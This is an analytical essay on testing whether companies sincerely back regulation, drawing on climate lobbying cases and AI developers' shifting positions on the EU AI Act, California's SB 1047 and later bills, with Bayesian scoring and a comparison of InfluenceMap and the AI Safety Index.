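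The company's use of its lobbyists' time supports the same conclusion. McCoy said he spoke to Senator Joe Manchin's office every week about President Biden's infrastructure plan, and that one international tax provision in the plan was worth close to $1 billion to ExxonMobil. He named eight senators the company was cultivating but, in Unearthed's account, none it was asking to introduce a carbon tax. This may be partly because the reporter had asked him about infrastructure.

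In August 2021 the Climate Leadership Council, which promotes a carbon tax, suspended ExxonMobil's membership. The council cared more about the policy than about keeping a prominent member, so the suspension is some evidence that a well-informed ally doubted the company. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the council also had to protect its own credibility after the video came out.

People can sincerely support an unpopular policy. Campaigners often spend decades on a proposal that lacks a majority, but they use their money to build one. A company that sincerely wants an infeasible policy should do the same, for example by finding sponsors or paying for the drafting of a bill. If it does nothing to improve the policy's chances, its endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity.

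### Recommending duties for other companies

Large AI developers have also recommended specific rules that could pass but that put most of the burden on their customers. The clearest record comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 put the heaviest duties on AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as education or law enforcement. It didn't cover general-purpose systems, which customers can adapt to almost any purpose. In 2022 France, then chair of the Council of member states, proposed some duties for the companies that provide those systems.

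*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) published the responses that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had obtained under freedom of information rules. Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose systems. It wrote that such systems were not high-risk in themselves, and that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. At a conference in April 2022, Google vice president Marian Croak had called for a clearer division of responsibility between providers, deployers and users. According to Schyns, this meant that a company adapting a model for a high-risk task should be the one to comply with the Act.

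That autumn, Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a trade group Microsoft helped found, organized a letter asking the EU institutions to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. The signatories objected that the Czech text would subject all such tools to most of the Act's requirements regardless of risk, and BSA warned that it would burden developers of every size. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised his members not to sign. He saw no benefit for them, and Schyns argues that exempting the model makers would have left small companies with the duties.

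By September 2023 Microsoft had changed its position somewhat. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper for the final negotiations, accepted the European Parliament's plan for separate duties on providers of foundation models. It supported requiring those providers to give their customers technical documentation, and accepted labels on AI-generated images, audio and video.

The same paper asked lawmakers to narrow most of the duties on model providers:

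- Providers would have to address "identified" risks, where the Parliament's text had "reasonably foreseeable" ones.
- Lawmakers would delete the references to independent experts, although Microsoft had committed to arrange outside audits of its own most capable new models.
- Providers would no longer have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.
- A company that turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one would take on the provider's legal duties for it.

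Microsoft has a good reason for the last request. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants knows what it is doing with the model, and the model's developer may not. For some other risks the developer knows more, because the bank can't inspect the training data or test the model as thoroughly. A fair division would match each company's duties to what it knows and controls. Microsoft's paper divided duties this way for documentation but not for independent testing, where the developer usually knows more than the customer. Microsoft's stated objection was that there were too few qualified auditors.

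The proposals would have left Microsoft with some costs, because it also sells finished applications and would sometimes have been the company at the end of the chain. But it accepted duties for foundation models after ChatGPT's release and after the Parliament had voted for them, so that part of the paper could reflect either a sincere change of mind or an attempt to make the best of a likely defeat.

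*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) repeats the charge that developers wanted to push duties downstream, but it cites Schyns, so it doesn't confirm the charge independently. The companies' own statements are better evidence, and they are fairly clear.

The materials-first claim has the same structure as these proposals, since an AI developer asks the government to regulate DNA suppliers. People often recommend duties for others because those others are in the best position to act, and DNA suppliers may be. But a company can't show that it wants a rule just by agreeing that someone else should follow it. It also has to lobby for the rule, help fund it, or accept duties on its own products.

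### When a cost is really an advantage

An analyst can also give a company too much credit for requesting rules on itself. A rule that raises a company's costs a little and its competitors' costs a lot may leave the company better off, because customers move to it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analyzed this strategy, known as raising rivals' costs, in the 1980s.

For example, in 2004 Colorado's largest utility, Xcel Energy, opposed a ballot measure requiring more renewable power, but voters passed it. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while the rule was a much greater burden on its biggest competitors, whose natural gas plants were older and less efficient. In 2007 Xcel joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

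Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), studied whether this motive explains why some firms support climate regulation. In her model, two firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who then sets the strictness of regulation, r. Afterward the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Regulation raises firm i's cost per unit by r divided by F, where F measures how easily the firm can adapt. Its profit is then

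(1/9) × (α + r × (1/Fⱼ − 2/Fᵢ))²,

where α measures the size of the market and j is the other firm. Profit rises with regulation only if Fᵢ is more than twice Fⱼ. In other words, regulation must raise the firm's unit costs by less than half as much as its rival's.

A small cost advantage over a rival isn't enough for a firm to profit from regulation, as these invented numbers show. If α is 100 and r is 10, each firm earns 1,111 without regulation. If regulation adds 2.5 to firm i's unit cost and 10 to its rival's, firm i's profit rises to 1,225 and the rival's falls to 756. If regulation adds 6.7 to firm i's unit cost and the rival's increase stays at 10, firm i's profit falls to 1,037, even though the rule hurts the rival more.

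Kennard tested the argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, the cap-and-trade bill the US House passed in June 2009. Lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company took, so she counted a firm as a supporter only if it reported lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. Her sample started with 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries, but she could analyze fewer because some financial data were missing.

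Kennard calculated the share of each firm's industry competitors that were in areas likely to have high adjustment costs, identified either by heavy coal use at power plants or by coal reserves. Firms with a larger share of such competitors were more likely to lobby for the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised the probability by around 70 percent of the base rate. The amount of coal power used in a firm's own area made little difference.

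Kennard warns that the results are correlations. A firm's location is only a rough guide to what it or its rivals would pay. Supportive lobbying was also rare, so its probability is still small after a 70 percent increase. The finding does fit individual cases. Alcoa, an aluminum company that was among the bill's most vocal supporters, had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, while its competitor Noranda, which opposed the bill, ran its only smelter largely on coal power.

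Xcel apparently did want the stricter standard in 2007, so its support was sincere, but its compliance costs should not be counted as a sacrifice. It also had an interest only in rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, so it might have withdrawn its support if lawmakers had amended such a rule to help older plants. An analyst can check for this by looking at how a company reacts to proposals to lighten its rivals' burden.

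AI developers that ask for regulation often face the suspicion that they want an advantage over competitors. Vipra and Korinek point out that compliance has large fixed costs, which big companies can spread over more sales, so the regulation that the heads of Google and OpenAI have called for could strengthen those companies' hold on the market. The accusation fits some rules better than others. Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for developers with very large revenues, so a large developer that supports the law isn't placing those duties on start-ups. It might still gain on a competitor of similar size that has invested less in safety.

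An AI developer has little competitive motive to support DNA screening, because AI developers and DNA suppliers don't compete. DNA synthesis firms that already screen their orders do have such a motive when they ask the government to make their competitors do the same.

### What would count as passing

A company passes the acceptance test if it backs, at its own expense, a specific measure that could pass and would work. The measure should be a numbered bill or a published regulatory text, so that any later attempt to weaken it is visible. People without a stake in the company should judge whether the measure would work. To judge whether it could pass, an analyst can look for sponsors in both parties and a scheduled hearing. If it is unlikely to pass, the company should be spending money to improve its chances.

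The company's net expense is what it spends minus what it gains from the same action, such as goodwill or a lower chance of rules on AI models.

A developer could meet this standard with fairly ordinary steps. It could endorse a screening bill by number and hire a lobbying firm to work only on that bill, so that the fee would appear on a separate lobbying report (Form LD-2). It could help pay for small suppliers to adopt screening software and give an independent body the power to report on the results. It could also tell the bill's sponsor in writing that it would support the bill even with testing requirements for AI models added.

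Few companies will do all of this, and falling short doesn't prove that a company is strategic. A developer with only a slight preference for screening won't pay much for it. An analyst should record such a company's position as untested, or as a weak preference if it has passed up a good opportunity to help. The analyst should judge the company more harshly if helping would have cost almost nothing, for example if a developer has praised screening for two years but doesn't send a public letter of support when the sponsor of a screening bill asks for one.

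## What happens to the position once the threat of regulation passes

Once a bill on AI models fails, a developer that wants no rule at all loses most of its reason to spend money on DNA screening. The reversal test therefore compares what the company did for screening before the bill failed with what it does afterwards.

### Setting up the comparison

The analyst dates the rise and fall of the threat before reading the company's statements, using events the company didn't control, such as a bill's introduction, an election or a veto. An analyst who reads the statements first can usually find a date that makes the change in position look large.

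The analyst should compare periods of equal length before and after the threat of regulation falls. If a company wrote six letters in the two years before a veto and two in the six months after, its rate rose slightly, from three a year to four. The analyst should also count the company's chances to support regulation in each period, such as hearings on a screening bill, requests for comment and appeals from a sponsor. If nobody introduced a screening bill in the second period, the company couldn't have endorsed one.

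Support can also fade for reasons unrelated to the threat. Reporters lose interest, a sponsor retires, or a new draft is worse than the old one. So the analyst needs comparison companies that care about the alternative but that the failed rule would not have touched. For DNA screening, drug companies might serve, since they buy synthetic DNA and don't train the largest AI models. Let B and A be the shares of chances to help that a company took before and after the threat fell, with 1 marking the developer and 2 the comparison group. The change that the analyst can attribute to the threat is

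(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂).

Suppose a developer supported screening at six of eight chances before a model bill failed and at two of eight afterwards, a drop of 50 percentage points. Drug companies went from four of eight to three of eight, a drop of 12.5 points. The difference is 37.5 points. If the drug companies had dropped as far as the developer, the likelier cause would be something that affected both, such as a badly drafted screening bill. (These numbers are invented.)

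Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the threat, which is hard to check with a handful of companies. Small counts are also a problem, since with eight chances in a window, one extra letter changes the share by 12.5 percentage points.

The threat of regulation also rarely falls to zero. In the earlier numerical model, a firm that expected to lose little from screening kept supporting it until almost no threat of rules on AI models remained. Continued support is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if another bill to regulate AI models appeared within a few months.

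### The companies that left the climate coalition

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a group of some 30 businesses and environmental groups that pressed for quick national legislation on greenhouse gases, according to Petroleum News' *BP, Conoco drop out of USCAP; Shell stays* (2010). Its blueprint was the basis for the cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in June 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The bill then stalled in the Senate. On January 19, 2010, Republicans won a special election in Massachusetts, which left Democrats one vote short of the sixty they needed to overcome a filibuster. Four weeks later, BP America, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their memberships.

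ConocoPhillips (2010) said that the House bill and the Senate proposals disadvantaged transport, penalized American refineries relative to foreign competitors and ignored what natural gas could do to cut emissions. It still claimed a "strong commitment" to a federal law with mandatory reductions, but named no bill it would support. BP's spokesman Ronnie Chappell blamed concessions to the coal industry, which he said would keep demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). IndustryWeek's *Caterpillar, ConocoPhillips, BP America Leave Climate Coalition* (2010) attributed the complaint about gas to all three companies, though Caterpillar does not produce gas.

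*ConocoPhillips, BP and Caterpillar Quit USCAP* (Mufson, 2010) reported that the coalition kept 28 members. Shell was the only oil company left, and the power companies AES and Alstom Power and the aerospace firm Honeywell had joined the year before, according to *Oil Companies Abandon Climate Partnership* (Mother Jones, 2010). Shell is a useful comparison because it also refined oil and produced gas in the United States, so at least some of ConocoPhillips's reasons for leaving applied to it. It isn't a proper control, because the bill would have regulated Shell too, and a carbon cap affects so much of the economy that an analyst would struggle to find a large company outside its reach.

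On these facts, the three companies seem to have backed climate legislation while it looked likely and left when it didn't. The dates for ConocoPhillips don't quite fit. Red Cavaney, one of its senior vice presidents, testified in favor of climate action in April 2009, but by August the company was urging people to tell their senators to oppose the House bill, according to Mother Jones. The House had passed the bill only weeks earlier, so the threat of regulation was near its peak. ConocoPhillips changed course when it saw what the House had passed, and made the change official by resigning six months later. It may have disliked the text or been holding out for better terms. Caterpillar had also been hedging, since it belonged to a coal industry group that was campaigning against the same bill.

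Climate regulation was still a threat in February 2010. In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which opened the way to rules without a vote in Congress. A company that feared the agency more than a new law still had a reason to stay in the coalition.

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership thanked the three companies that left it for their "invaluable assistance," according to Roll Call's *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010). That statement gives little help in judging the companies' sincerity. The Climate Leadership Council was harsher with ExxonMobil, which it suspended in 2021.

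BP's later conduct shows why an analyst should fix the time windows in advance. In February 2020 BP reviewed 30 trade associations and said it would leave three of them because they disagreed with it on climate policy (Parian, 2020, *BP releases trade associations report ensuring alignment on climate change*). Comparing 2009 with 2010 would show BP abandoning climate policy, while comparing 2010 with 2020 would show BP embracing it. The second comparison reveals little about what BP wanted in 2009, because by 2020 it had a different chief executive and most governments had signed the Paris Agreement.

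### After the veto of SB 1047

The threat of regulation from California's SB 1047 has clearer start and end dates. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It would have required developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to disclose how they prevent large-scale harms and when they would shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The bill was alive for just under eight months, so an equal period after the veto, for comparison, ends in late May 2025.

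On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for the most capable models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level," and that federal agencies were best placed to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and the new board, that objection was about who would regulate rather than what they would require.

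OpenAI proposed federal action as an alternative to SB 1047, and Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, the third would fund AI education, and none would impose a duty on developers. OpenAI was already asking for much less from Washington than SB 1047 would have required.

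After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI again scaled back the regulation it asked for. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) proposed a federal partnership with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." Participating companies would receive protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, more than five months after the veto. The submission mentioned the institute that OpenAI had wanted Congress to back only as a body that the government might reimagine.

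Other opponents of the bill moved in a similar direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had told Newsom that government had an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal work. Google, which had also opposed the bill, asked the White House in 2025 to override "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, as TechTarget reported. The Business Roundtable, a cross-industry association of chief executives, complained about fragmented state laws in the same round of comments, according to Just Security. Its members are the nearest thing to a comparison group, since SB 1047 would never have covered most of them. Their complaint suggests that companies' new emphasis on overriding states partly reflected a general business mood rather than a response to the veto. That mood doesn't explain why OpenAI's federal proposal became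 voluntary.

| Date | Threat to OpenAI | What OpenAI wanted from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No bill close to passing | Licenses, safety tests and independent audits |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 close to passing | Federal rules in place of state ones; support for three bills without duties on developers |
| March 2025 | SB 1047 vetoed | A voluntary partnership and protection from state rules |
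| June 2026 | Laws in California and New York, another close in Illinois | Annual audits, and federal testing that could not block a release |
| September 2026 | Public alarm after the Hugging Face break-in | Mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting |

OpenAI asked for the least regulation in early 2025, when the threat was lowest, and for more as the threat returned, as a strategic company would. The first row doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI asked for the most in 2023, when no bill was near passage. That may still have been strategic, since it could safely praise licensing that Congress wasn't about to enact, much as ExxonMobil could praise a carbon tax. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have spoken the same way.

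### Altman's two hearings

Sam Altman set out OpenAI's 2023 position before a Senate subcommittee on May 16 of that year. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He also proposed audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a license, Altman answered, "We've been calling for this."

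He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across many fields, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him for a threshold, he suggested a model that could help create new biological agents.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, with Republicans now in the majority. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Cruz's question was leading, and Senator Brian Schatz pointed out that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval. But two years earlier, Altman had himself proposed a form of prior approval, a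 license that an agency could withhold, with tests to pass before release. At the 2025 hearing, he didn't say that a narrower scheme would be acceptable.

Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good." He said he had become more cautious because he had "learned more about how the world works" and now worried more about policy going too far. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party now held power.

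The limits Altman set in 2023 make the change harder to explain. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement to the committee, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident that AGI would arrive "during President Trump's time in office." By his own account, the systems he had wanted to license were now at most a few years away. In the statement, he mentioned OpenAI's own safety testing but proposed no license, outside test or agency.

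A smaller exchange is a better test, because it concerned the federal alternative OpenAI had offered during the fight over SB 1047. One of the three bills Kwon endorsed in August 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act, came from Senator Maria Cantwell. At the 2025 hearing she lamented that her bills had stalled and asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, to set standards. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Setting standards was only part of what the bill covered, and Altman later said he was fine with a government body adopting standards that industry had worked out. But nine months earlier OpenAI had cited this bill as a reason for California to leave regulation to the federal government. AMD, which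 makes chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, were both more supportive of federal standards than OpenAI was, though rules on models would have affected them only through their customers.

### Telling a reversal from a change of mind

A company ought to change its position when it learns something new, so a change alone doesn't prove bad faith. But a company that changes its position because of new evidence should be able to name that evidence, which should predate the change and support it. In his March 2025 submission, Lehane cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing." R1 appeared after the veto, and a company could reasonably conclude from it that slower American releases had become a greater disadvantage. The evidence about danger supported the opposite change. The o3 results against expert virologists,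 which came out before Altman's testimony, brought OpenAI closer to the biological threshold he had suggested in 2023. Altman cited no fact in his remark about how the world works, so nobody can check it.

A company may still want a policy after a new administration makes it harder to get. In March 2025 Lehane described to Axios a "real focus from the administration" on competitiveness. A year later the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state rules without creating a new body to regulate AI, according to Goodwin (2026). A sincere supporter of licensing might well have stopped asking for it in that climate, but would have had less reason to call prior approval disastrous. He could have said that he still favored licenses but saw no way to get them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing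 his business and fitting in with the mood. The change of administration also can't explain why OpenAI called for mandatory rules in 2026, because the same president was still in office.

By then OpenAI had moved part of the way back toward Altman's first position. Its September 2026 request to Congress included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Whether these gates amount to the prior approval Altman rejected depends on who decides that a model has passed. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the developer could release a model over the government's objections.

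OpenAI attributed its change on the California bills to a jump in capabilities, which can be checked. But the Hugging Face break-in in July brought new evidence and a new political threat at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which one prompted the change. The bills' contents help a little. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that SB 813, one of the four, doesn't oblige developers to hire the independent assessors it creates. Supporting it is a small concession for a company that says its models have become much more dangerous.

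A company can also oppose one bill and support the next because the second is better. Amodei gave that reason for Anthropic's warmer view of SB 53, but OpenAI can't use it as easily. Kwon's main argument in 2024 was that biological and nuclear risks are the federal government's responsibility, which would count against any state law on those risks. OpenAI's policy agenda still treats them as a matter of national security, yet it supports the California, New York and Illinois laws, which all address them. Either OpenAI has abandoned the argument or it had other reasons for opposing SB 1047. The Chamber argued that the bill was premature, an objection that can stop applying over time without the Chamber changing its mind.

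### What a list of contradictions leaves out

Critics often argue against AI companies by listing the companies' contradictions. *Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, sets "What They Say" beside "What They Do" for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to one entry, Anthropic called on governments to create testing and auditing regimes, then lobbied against the testing and auditing that California proposed. According to another, OpenAI acknowledged the need for AI regulation, then lobbied the EU to reduce it.

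ControlAI's entries carry no dates, so readers can't tell whether the promise or the lobbying came first. OpenAI sent its best-known lobbying paper on the EU's AI Act in September 2022. If the promise ControlAI had in mind was Altman's 2023 testimony, the lobbying came first, and the pair might show a company becoming more open to regulation.

ControlAI also doesn't list what happened between the two halves. For Anthropic, that would include what the company disliked in California's proposal and whether it later backed a version without that feature. Anthropic later supported Illinois's law, which requires annual audits. That doesn't cancel the earlier lobbying, but it makes a general dislike of audits a poor explanation for it.

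The biggest weakness of ControlAI's list is that it has no comparison group. Any company that talks to many governments for several years will contradict itself at times. To show that AI developers do so more than others, or more when a rule threatens them, an analyst would have to count their consistent statements too and apply the same search to companies with less at stake. The list is still a helpful index of episodes to investigate. For each one, the analyst can record the date, the bills then pending, and any facts that emerged between the conflicting statements.

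### Commitments that outlast the bill

The reversal test can be applied only after the vote. A lawmaker who drops a bill on AI models in return for a company's help with DNA screening would find out perhaps a year later whether the company meant its offer. Before deciding, she can look at how the company behaved after earlier bills failed. For example, anyone weighing OpenAI's promises in 2026 could look at what it asked for after the SB 1047 veto. But one earlier episode is a small sample, and many companies have none.

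She can also ask, while the model bill is still pending, for commitments that will hold after it fails. A developer could give an independent body several years of funding, paid before the vote, to help small DNA suppliers adopt screening software. It could sign a public letter that names the screening bill, promises to support it in the next session whatever happens to the model bill, and commits to publishing a yearly account of that support. A court probably wouldn't enforce a promise to lobby, but reporters would easily notice if the company broke it.

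While the threat of regulation is serious, a strategic company will agree to many of these commitments, so agreeing doesn't prove that it is sincere. The commitments are still useful, because money already donated pays for screening software whatever the donor's motive. A refusal is more informative, because a company that wants screening for its own sake gives up little by promising to support it next year.

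The legislature can also keep the threat of regulation in place. A law could bring model rules into force on a fixed date unless a screening mandate has passed and has funding and working inspectors by then. Even a company that dislikes screening would then have a reason to help build the screening system. But its lobbyists can spend the intervening years asking for a later date.

OpenAI has made one promise of roughly the right kind: to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. Congress is due to adjourn in December 2026, according to The Business Times. If it leaves without passing a law, the 2027 state sessions will show whether OpenAI keeps its word. But Lehane promised support for legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem," so the company can choose which bills count. A state lawmaker could ask OpenAI to name the duties it will support, beginning with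 the annual independent audits it has already proposed for federal law.

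## Combining the tests, and what the result cannot show

The tests can disagree. A company may sign every letter, take different positions on matching bills in two legislatures, and then spend its own money on DNA screening a year after the danger of model rules has passed. An analyst can put such findings on one scale by repeating the calculation that earlier sections applied to single findings. Statisticians call it Bayes' rule, and its odds form is

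odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sincere) / P(evidence | strategic).

The odds are the probability that the company is sincere divided by the probability that it is strategic, so a 75 percent probability of sincerity means odds of 3. The probability of sincerity is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a company is sincere. The company then signs a public letter asking for mandatory screening. The analyst guesses that 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of strategic ones would sign, so the odds become 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, a probability of 53 percent.

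Then the rival rule on AI models fails. The analyst guesses that 60 percent of sincere companies would still spend their own money on screening, compared with 15 percent of strategic ones. If the company spends the money, the odds that it is sincere rise to 1.125 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 4.5, or a probability of 82 percent. If it doesn't, they fall to 1.125 × 0.4 / 0.85 = 0.53, or 35 percent.

The result depends on the guesses, and other analysts could reasonably make different ones.

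| Guesses | If the company spends | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 82% | 35% |
| 30 percent of strategic companies would spend | 69% | 39% |
| Only 20 percent of sincere companies would spend | 60% | 51% |
| The analyst starts at a 20 percent chance of sincerity | 53% | 12% |

In the third row, most sincere companies prefer screening only mildly and won't pay for it, so a company's failure to spend is almost no evidence about its sincerity. Publishing only the first row hides how much of the answer came from the guesses. No one can fully calibrate those guesses against past cases, because no archive lists which companies were sincere.

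Multiplying the ratios works only if each new finding adds something to the earlier ones. Suppose the company spends its money on a lobbying firm, and the firm files an LD-2 that names the screening bill. Nearly any company that hires the firm will have such a filing, whatever its motive, so the second ratio should compare sincere and strategic companies that have already spent the money. If 95 percent of the sincere companies and 90 percent of the strategic ones would have the filing, it raises the estimate only from 82 to 83 percent. Giving the filing a ratio of 4, the same as the spending, would wrongly raise the estimate to 95 percent.

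The same event often counts in more than one test. Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom belongs to both the record test and the jurisdiction test, but it is only one piece of evidence. Money spent after a model bill fails counts toward both the acceptance test and the reversal test. It is safer to list the events first and give each one a single ratio, however many tests it belongs to.

### How one group scores climate lobbying

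A scoring system for corporate lobbying on AI could build on one that already exists for climate policy. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a platform that covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations in September 2024. The think tank draws on seven kinds of public evidence: company websites, social media and other corporate media, answers to the environmental disclosure body CDP, submissions to governments, reliable press reports, statements by chief executives and chairs, and financial filings. It also files freedom of information requests. It has proposed adding lobbying disclosures but hasn't yet done so. Leaving them out matters less than it might seem, because many don't show which side the lobbying supported.

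Scorers give each piece of evidence a mark from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition. They compare a company's position on a specific proposal with the one put forward by the government body responsible for climate policy. They compare its other positions with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. A company that endorses a policy but asks for major conditions that would weaken it gets −1, the same mark as a company that is merely unsupportive.

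The system then combines the marks into a weighted average from 0 to 100. Submissions to governments and statements by top management carry the most weight, and positions on specific policies count for more than general remarks about climate change. Recent evidence counts for more than old evidence, and the system excludes anything older than five years. If a source contains nothing on a topic, its weight is shared equally among the other sources for that topic, so silence has no direct effect on the score.

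This treatment is fair to quiet companies, but it can overrate a company that speaks only once. If the only evidence of a company's position on a carbon tax is a friendly speech by its chief executive, that speech determines its whole score on the topic. InfluenceMap partly guards against this by separately measuring how actively each company engages and giving no overall score to those below a minimum.

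Trade associations are scored by the same method. Each company then gets a second score, an average of its associations' scores weighted by how close the company is to each one, on a scale from 1 to 10. A seat on the board raises the closeness rating, as does membership in a small association. A company can lower the rating by saying publicly and clearly that it disagrees with the association on climate change. The average also gives more weight to associations that businesspeople, officials and campaigners consider powerful. This is more careful than attributing everything an association does to its members or ignoring associations altogether.

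### How reliable the scores are

InfluenceMap designed the system to give identical results whoever does the scoring, but its methodology includes no figure for how often two scorers agree. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 80 percent of documents and would have agreed on 40 percent by chance, kappa is 0.67. Tran and colleagues reported 0.71 for finding citations in public comments and 1.00 for labeling them. Deciding whether a company's conditions would weaken a climate bill takes more judgment than spotting a citation, so agreement there could well be lower.

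The platform shows the passage behind each mark, with a link and a dated copy, so outsiders could re-score a sample. Companies can comment on their profiles at any time. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* notes that InfluenceMap discloses 18 philanthropic funders and that this backing should keep it going regardless of political polarization. InfluenceMap calls itself neutral on policy, but its methodology opens by describing opposition from powerful industries as a fundamental hurdle to climate action. That doesn't make its scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the missing agreement figure.

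Even with perfect agreement, the scores wouldn't measure sincerity. InfluenceMap says it doesn't offer insight into companies' internal decisions, and its system doesn't account for whether a policy could pass. ExxonMobil's endorsement of a carbon tax would probably have earned a positive mark, although its own lobbyist thought the tax would never happen. A company that praised a bill while it was advancing and dropped it afterwards might get the same middling score as one that had always been lukewarm, though an analyst could tell them apart because the platform dates its evidence.

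An AI version would need a different benchmark because, as Tran and colleagues point out, no single body can form an expert consensus on AI the way the IPCC does for climate. To judge sincerity, though, an analyst can use the company's own claim as the benchmark, as the record test does. The analyst would also have to record what the company gave up with each action, whether the measure could pass and how serious the threat of model rules was at the time.

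People should do most of the reading. Tran's team dropped attachments under two pages because these rarely contain evidence, but a sincerity analyst would want to see a one-page letter supporting a screening bill. Their language model also found only about 65 percent of authors' affiliations in test documents, though the team could take most affiliations from government records instead. With perhaps a dozen AI companies to cover, two people could read everything.

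### The AI Safety Index

The closest existing equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. One of its 37 indicators covers how companies engage with AI safety regulation, using evidence that includes public statements, consultation responses, testimony and trade association activity. The index sorts most entries for American and European developers by law, so a reader can compare a company's positions on the EU's AI Act with its positions on bills in California, New York and Illinois. None of the laws listed concerns DNA synthesis.

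| | InfluenceMap | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a mark | Each document, from −2 to +2 | A whole domain of indicators, from A+ to F |
| Weights | Set in advance by source and topic | Left to each expert reviewer |
| Trade associations | Scored, then weighted by the company's role | Listed as evidence |
| Missing evidence | No direct effect | Left to each expert reviewer |

Reviewers give a single grade for the policy indicator and nine others in its domain, on matters such as publishing a model's instructions and reporting incidents. A lawmaker therefore can't tell from OpenAI's B− how the panel judged its lobbying. The Future of Life Institute also doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

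Its written findings are closer to the record test. Reviewers found that conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of their safety rhetoric, and warned against treating stated commitments as a guide to practice. The index also fills some gaps in the comparison of states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed Illinois's SB 315. TechNet, which represents Google, opposed California's SB 53. These entries show the associations' positions, but not whether Google or Meta helped choose them.

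A single reader isn't enough, as the entry for OpenAI's position on SB 53 shows. The evidence sheet lists the company as having "no public stance," while the summary of reviewers' comments describes it as opposing the bill. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to accept other ways to comply, which supports a third reading, that the company wanted to weaken the duty without fighting the bill. All three readings come from much the same record, but an analyst who chose "opposed" would judge OpenAI more harshly than one who chose "no stance."

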